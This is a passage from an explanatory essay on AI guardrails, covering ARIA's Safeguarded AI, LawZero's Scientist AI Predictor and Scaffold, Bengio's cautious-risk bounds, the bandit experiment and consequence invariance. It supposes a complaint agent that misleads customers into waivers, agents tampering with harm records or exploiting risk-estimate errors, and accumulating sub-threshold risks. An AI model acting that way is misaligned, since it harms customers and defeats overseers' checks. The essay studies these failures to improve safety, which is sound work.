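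A learned estimate of harm can also be too cautious. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 instead of 0 for the camera-based tasks because their cost models gave small positive values even in safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might have rejected every plan. In tasks with simpler sensor data, they calculated the cost from the predicted sensor readings instead of using the learned cost model, and could set the limit to 0. That arrangement is the closest to LeCun's fixed cost applied to predicted states, and it worked where a short formula could define harm.

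Even so, the robots were simulated, the simulator reported every collision during training, and each task needed its own training run. The results provide little evidence about harms that no sensor records. They are relevant to LeCun's choice of world model, though, because SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on the size of its internal summaries and on training it to reconstruct what its sensors would show. A JEPA deliberately omits that reconstruction. Before relying on guardrails in such a system, its designers would need to test whether its summaries still contain the details the guardrails depend on.

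## A separate predictor that vetoes risky actions: Scientist AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a way to build AI systems that come with quantitative evidence of safety. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) summarises its three parts. A world model predicts what will happen, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification. For the complaint agent, the world model would predict how a customer responds to each reply. The specification might be that no customer should sign away a valid claim by mistake, and the verifier would check whether a reply makes that too likely.

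LeCun's planner has versions of all three parts, but it computes its guardrail costs from the same predictions it uses to search for effective plans. Alternatively, a separate system can judge the risk, so that a reward-trained agent can propose an action but can't decide whether it is safe enough.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British public research funder, backs a £59 million programme based on the three-part approach. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

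The programme has since changed course. Its current director, Ammann, explained in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that frontier AI had improved faster than expected and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled one technical area and moved the £18 million meant for it from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for mathematical verification. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical processes, which were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA says events have since ruled out that possibility.

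The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents write software, control systems and scientific models, along with proofs that they meet a specification. A specification could cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Finding a proof may take AI systems a lot of work, but a small, trusted program can check it, so users don't have to trust the AI that found it. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an encouraging precedent there from an American military research programme, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

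A proof covers only the parts of the world that its model includes. No one has a formal model of how a quiet customer reads a waiver, so a verifier for the complaint agent would have to estimate the risk from evidence.

### A predictor beside a reward-trained agent

The nonprofit LawZero, led by University of Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI to make such estimates. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor's training does not reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, whereas developers train chatbots to please their users.

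The Predictor doesn't act. Ordinary program code around it, called the Scaffold, can pair it with a reward-trained agent as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The Predictor estimates the probability that the action will lead to an outcome that the designers have defined as harmful.
3. It makes the same estimate for a cautious default action.
4. If the proposed action increases the risk by more than a chosen threshold, the Scaffold blocks it and uses the default.

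The complaint agent would keep proposing misleading waivers to silence customers, because the guardrail doesn't change what the agent has learned. The customers' protection depends on how well the Predictor estimates harm and on how the Scaffold uses the estimate.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the true risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compared this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, when one member is right but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. Always following the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, but some members are more credible than others, so their predictions need weighting.

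The weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities. A theory τ starts with a prior plausibility *P*(τ), which the system multiplies by the probability that the theory gave to each observation *z* in the data *D*:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\ \propto\ P(\tau)\prod_{z\in D}P_\tau(z)$$

The system then picks the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. With *H* for harm and *x* for the situation and the proposed action, this cautious theory is

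$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau,D)$$

The guardrail uses the probability of harm under this theory, without multiplying it by the theory's plausibility. Suppose the company has two theories about what happens when a quiet customer receives the waiver. Harm here means that the customer signs the waiver without understanding it.

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
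|---|---|---|---|
| A: customers usually understand the waiver | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| B: customers often misunderstand it | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 0.014 + 0.12 = 0.134. Theory B has the higher product, so the cautious estimate is 0.4. If the guardrail blocks anything above 0.2, the agent can send the waiver under the averaging rule but not under the cautious one.

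The cautious rule still ignores far-fetched disasters, because a theory with a plausibility of 0.001 that predicts certain harm has a product of only 0.001. The estimate can also drop suddenly from 0.4 to 0.02, because A has the higher product once new evidence reduces B's plausibility below about 4.8%. If B is true but a misleading run of company records has reduced its plausibility this far, the guardrail will permit a waiver with a 40% risk.

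### When the bound holds

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This version of the result requires independent observations from a process that doesn't change. The system must also choose from a finite or countably infinite list of distinct theories that includes the true theory and gives it a prior probability above zero.

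Under these conditions, the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one and stays there. Any other theory is then less plausible, so its product can be as high only if it predicts at least as much harm. The cautious theory therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a company can't use it to tell whether its records are sufficient.

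An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next and it changes its behaviour as it learns. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's plausibility never falls below δ times its starting value. They explain this with an imaginary stock whose price is 1 divided by that plausibility. Holding the stock never makes money on average, so the chance that its price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty.

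The guardrail for dependent data ranks the theories by plausibility. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and every theory ranked above it. The harm estimate is the highest prediction among the theories it keeps. In the waiver example, the guardrail always keeps A. B has 0.3 of the total plausibility, so the guardrail keeps it only if α is at most 0.3. The harm estimate is 0.4 with B included and 0.02 without it.

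This estimate is at least the true risk at every time step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^{*})$$

where *P*(τ\*) is the prior plausibility of the true theory. With 1,024 equally plausible theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Realistic theories of human behaviour would need a far longer list. If a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, a true theory 1,000 bits long starts at around 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The guardrail would then have to listen to theories so implausible that it might block almost everything.

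The shields described earlier needed a known model of the environment. This method instead needs the true model to be on its list of candidate theories. If it isn't, the evidence may favour the closest available theory, which could still underestimate harm.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Under one theory, the data show when harm occurs, and under another, they show when someone records harm. No data can separate the two as long as the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harmful could block the first attempt. The complaint agent's data may favour the wrong theory from the start, because quiet customers seldom report harm.

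### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. There were ten options, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. The rewards depended on a single hidden list, also of ten zeros and ones. An option's average reward was the number of positions where both its own list and the hidden list had a one, and each actual reward varied randomly around that average.

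If a single reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical episode, so the agent's preference for high rewards made an explosion more likely. They intended this to imitate cases in which a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected all ten options.

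They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several rejection thresholds. The highest threshold they discuss is a 10% chance of exploding on the next step. "Deaths" are explosions.

| How the guardrail estimated harm | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| From the true hidden list, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at 10% |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds and frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than a guardrail that knew the truth |
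| Theory with the highest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Most harmful theory in the set, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at higher thresholds, because it rejected almost everything |
| Most harmful theory in the set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Most harmful theory in the set, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, but at 10% early deaths began to reduce it |

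Even perfect knowledge didn't prevent deaths at the 10% threshold. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying, so a limit that seems strict for one step can allow a high total risk over an episode. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 25 steps would require a limit of about 0.04% per step.

The theorem behind the highest-product rule assumes independent data and distinct theories. The experiment had neither, so the theorem does not cover the rule's result here. The rule was safe in this test mainly because it was so strict. The averaging rule has no guarantee, but it did about as well as the set rule with an intermediate α. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a rule to combine a guarantee with good performance.

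In a second test, the agent chose options at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. The set rule's estimate equalled or exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem required. But when α was large, the estimate was usually too low for options with a true risk of 50%. Most of the overestimates were for safer options, so a guardrail can seem cautious overall and still fail to block the actions that most need blocking.

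### Separating claims from facts

The bandit's 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to check them all. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train a neural network to approximate the posterior for statements in ordinary language. They begin with the training data. A language model learns to continue human text, and they worry that it may also learn to imitate the aims, lies and fear of death expressed there.

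The proposed remedy, contextualisation, labels each record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else is a communication act, meaning a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website stated it.

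Training must then also account for whether the claim itself is true. Suppose the record shows that a clerk at the company wrote that a customer was satisfied with her settlement. She may have been satisfied, the clerk may have wanted to close the case, or she may have signed without understanding what she was giving up. A second network, the Explainer, proposes explanations like these, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. The Predictor can use other evidence, such as research on how people read legal documents, to judge what the customer's silence means.

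Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about the world, and not just about what people say, because one fact can explain many claims. If a drug lowers blood pressure, for instance, that explains why different doctors report it in different languages. They present this as an assumption to test. Researchers could check, for example, whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether it answers "X is true" differently from "a doctor said X".

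The paper specifies what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it or report results from a trained Predictor. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning such a model on contextualised data as an experiment, though, to see whether the method makes it safer or better at reasoning.

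### Consequence invariance

Even a system trained only to predict could make its predictions more accurate by changing the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil to make sure it does. A Predictor could do something similar if its answers influenced events and its training rewarded accurate forecasts of those events.

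Consequence invariance is the requirement that nothing in training depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. This covers the training objective, the way the network updates its weights, and the choice of which saved version to release. The requirement rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts, because this could select a version that makes its own forecasts come true. Developers can instead compare the versions on a fixed set of existing data. They can use data about what happens after release to train a later Predictor, but not the current one.

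The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, and the guardrail relies on this to predict what would happen if the agent sent the waiver. The rule is stricter than MONA, which still allows immediate rewards.

The requirement applies to the company as well as its software. Suppose the company tries five Predictors as guardrails and keeps the one that lets its complaint agent earn the most. Even if the training program never contained a reward, the company has then selected a Predictor for its effects, and probably one that underestimates the harm of waivers.

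The paper also gives a mathematical definition. It considers every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a rearrangement, a consequence-invariant Predictor *Q* must satisfy

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every statement *y* and context *x* it can be asked about. The exact posterior always meets this condition. A real Predictor makes errors and usually won't, so Bengio and colleagues require only that its training treats rearranged futures alike.

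They illustrate the definition with a point that moves left or right along a line, starting at 0. The Predictor publishes the chance that the next step will be to the right, and publishing it influences the step. Let *b*(*z*) be the Predictor's published chance at position *z*, minus one half. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant Predictor must have

$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

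A Predictor that steered the point to +5 would favour steps to the right at both −3 and 3, which breaks this rule, but one that steered it back to 0 would satisfy the rule. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Sending a customer a waiver and paying a refund aren't mirror images, so this kind of symmetry may offer little protection in that case. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that invariance is difficult to test from a system's behaviour alone.

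### The argument against coordinated deception

Without a reward for steering, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this risk using the exact posterior, not the Predictor.

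They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, meaning a similar overall distance from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

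The proof takes two lines. In each band, the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all the bands is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The difficult part is showing that *R* and *C* are small.

For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. A guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. For *C*, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would lead the Predictor towards such a rare combination.

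However, a neural network's mistakes are not independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. A Predictor that has learned to classify flattery as harmless could misjudge thousands of flattering messages for the same reason. One error about how customers read waivers would affect its predictions about every quiet customer. If 1% of Predictors had such an error, *R* could be near 1% instead of 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Training may also favour simple mistakes like these over complicated ones, which would make *C* larger.

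Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, that their figure is only an illustration, and that nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too high by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is low. The theorem therefore sets out what researchers would have to establish, but doesn't show that a particular Predictor is safe.

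The guarantee also requires informative data that nobody has chosen to push the posterior towards a harmful result. The causes that operated in the past must continue to operate. The exact posterior must itself be safe when used behind the guardrail, and developers would have to check this for each application. The theorem covers hidden goals within one Predictor, but not misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through cleverly written queries, groups of interacting Predictors, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

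A related problem is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. LawZero's partial solution is to have the Explainer give reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor assign each reason a probability. If the reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this check could miss information that the network can't express in words.

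### Whether safety reduces accuracy

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This is plausible in one respect, because the Predictor would have to give wrong probabilities to deceive the guardrail, and training penalises those. A perfectly accurate Predictor would match the posterior, so it could not alter its probabilities to serve a hidden plan.

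But the theorem doesn't prove that a Predictor becomes safer as its accuracy improves, because the limit *C* × *R* is the same at every stage of training. Accuracy here also means agreement with the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. If the company's data contain no evidence of the harm to quiet customers, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will still underestimate that harm.

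The whole system also sacrifices some usefulness for safety. In a LawZero example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer, even though the figure may be accurate. For the complaint agent, vetoing the waiver reduces profit as much as banning it with an action filter. Consequence invariance may also reduce usefulness, because it rules out training the Predictor with rewards for what its answers achieve.

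LawZero's claim is therefore best read as a claim about the Predictor. An accurate Predictor might let a company set a less strict threshold and block fewer good actions, but the company would still block some.

### How cautious the new guardrail is

The 2026 guardrail measures risk differently from the one in the bandit experiment. It uses log-odds, where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

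$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\big)$$

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. If the risk without an answer were 1% in the toxin example, Δ would be about 3.7. Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. A rise in risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives a Δ of 2.3, but a rise from 50% to 55% gives only 0.2. To prevent common harms as well, designers would need a very low threshold or a second rule.

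The Predictor's estimate is also an average over theories. In the waiver example, suppose the risk without the waiver is 1%. The average estimate of 0.134 gives a Δ of 2.7, and theory B's estimate of 0.4 gives 4.2. At a threshold of 3, the new guardrail would permit the waiver, which the cautious 2024 rule would block. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for errors, but the 2024 bound doesn't apply to this estimate.

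One reason to use an average is that it is easier to compute. No computer can calculate the exact posterior over all theories of the world, so a network has to learn to approximate it. The cautious rule also requires searching, each time the agent acts, for a plausible theory under which the action is likely to cause harm. The 2024 paper lists both tasks as open problems, along with the danger that the agent will learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. LawZero's response to approximation errors is to leave a safety margin and withhold answers when uncertainty is high.

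The cautious rule could also veto harmless actions that look dangerous under certain simple theories. These theories, which appear in Cohen and colleagues' result on imitation, fit all past data but predict a drastic change after the next unprecedented event. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might limit this problem.

### Defining harm and adding it up

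Designers have to define harm, but they can do so in ordinary language. The Predictor can spread its probability over several interpretations of that definition, so an ambiguous case raises the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and the Predictor isn't trained to optimise for it.

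That reply is weaker when a reward-trained agent proposes the actions. The complaint agent can switch to stalling if the definition covers only waivers, as it can with an action filter. Like Overman and Bayati's method, the guardrail needs a harmless default action. Silence is often harmless when a Predictor only answers questions, but not when a customer has a valid claim.

Small risks can add up over many steps. Suppose a harm starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and each action adds 0.1 to its log-odds, too little to trigger the guardrail. If the increases accumulate, 100 such actions raise the probability to 69%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions. They leave the details to future work, including when the budget should reset. If a company reset it for each message, the agent could keep asking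 for more receipts.

### Agency in the surrounding code

Another objection is that the Scaffold reintroduces goal-seeking, even if the Predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues agree that a system can be an agent even when its Predictor isn't, for example when the Scaffold also consults an untrusted agent. They want all such goal-seeking to be explicit, with written criteria that people can audit.

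The criteria matter because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may reassure them. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so the Scaffold has to choose between them on other grounds, and its choice affects what happens to the bank. LawZero's design allows the Scaffold to choose the safer forecast by a stated rule.

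In the complaint system, however, the Scaffold might be a page of clear code while the agent's reasons for proposing a reply remain hidden in its weights. The agent's influence then depends on how many of its proposals the guardrail permits, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover that combination.

### The race with more capable agents

A guardrail has to recognise harmful plans made by the agent it supervises. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail AI must be at least as smart as that agent. LawZero started with over a dozen researchers and about $30 million, far less than developers of frontier models spend. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first, starting with open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

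Those systems will continue to improve in the meantime. ARIA changed course after AI progress outpaced its gatekeeper plan within about two years, and the same could happen to Scientist AI. LawZero presented a mathematical framework in July 2026, but its Predictor still needs a working method for labelling data and a test on an agent capable enough to look for the guardrail's mistakes.
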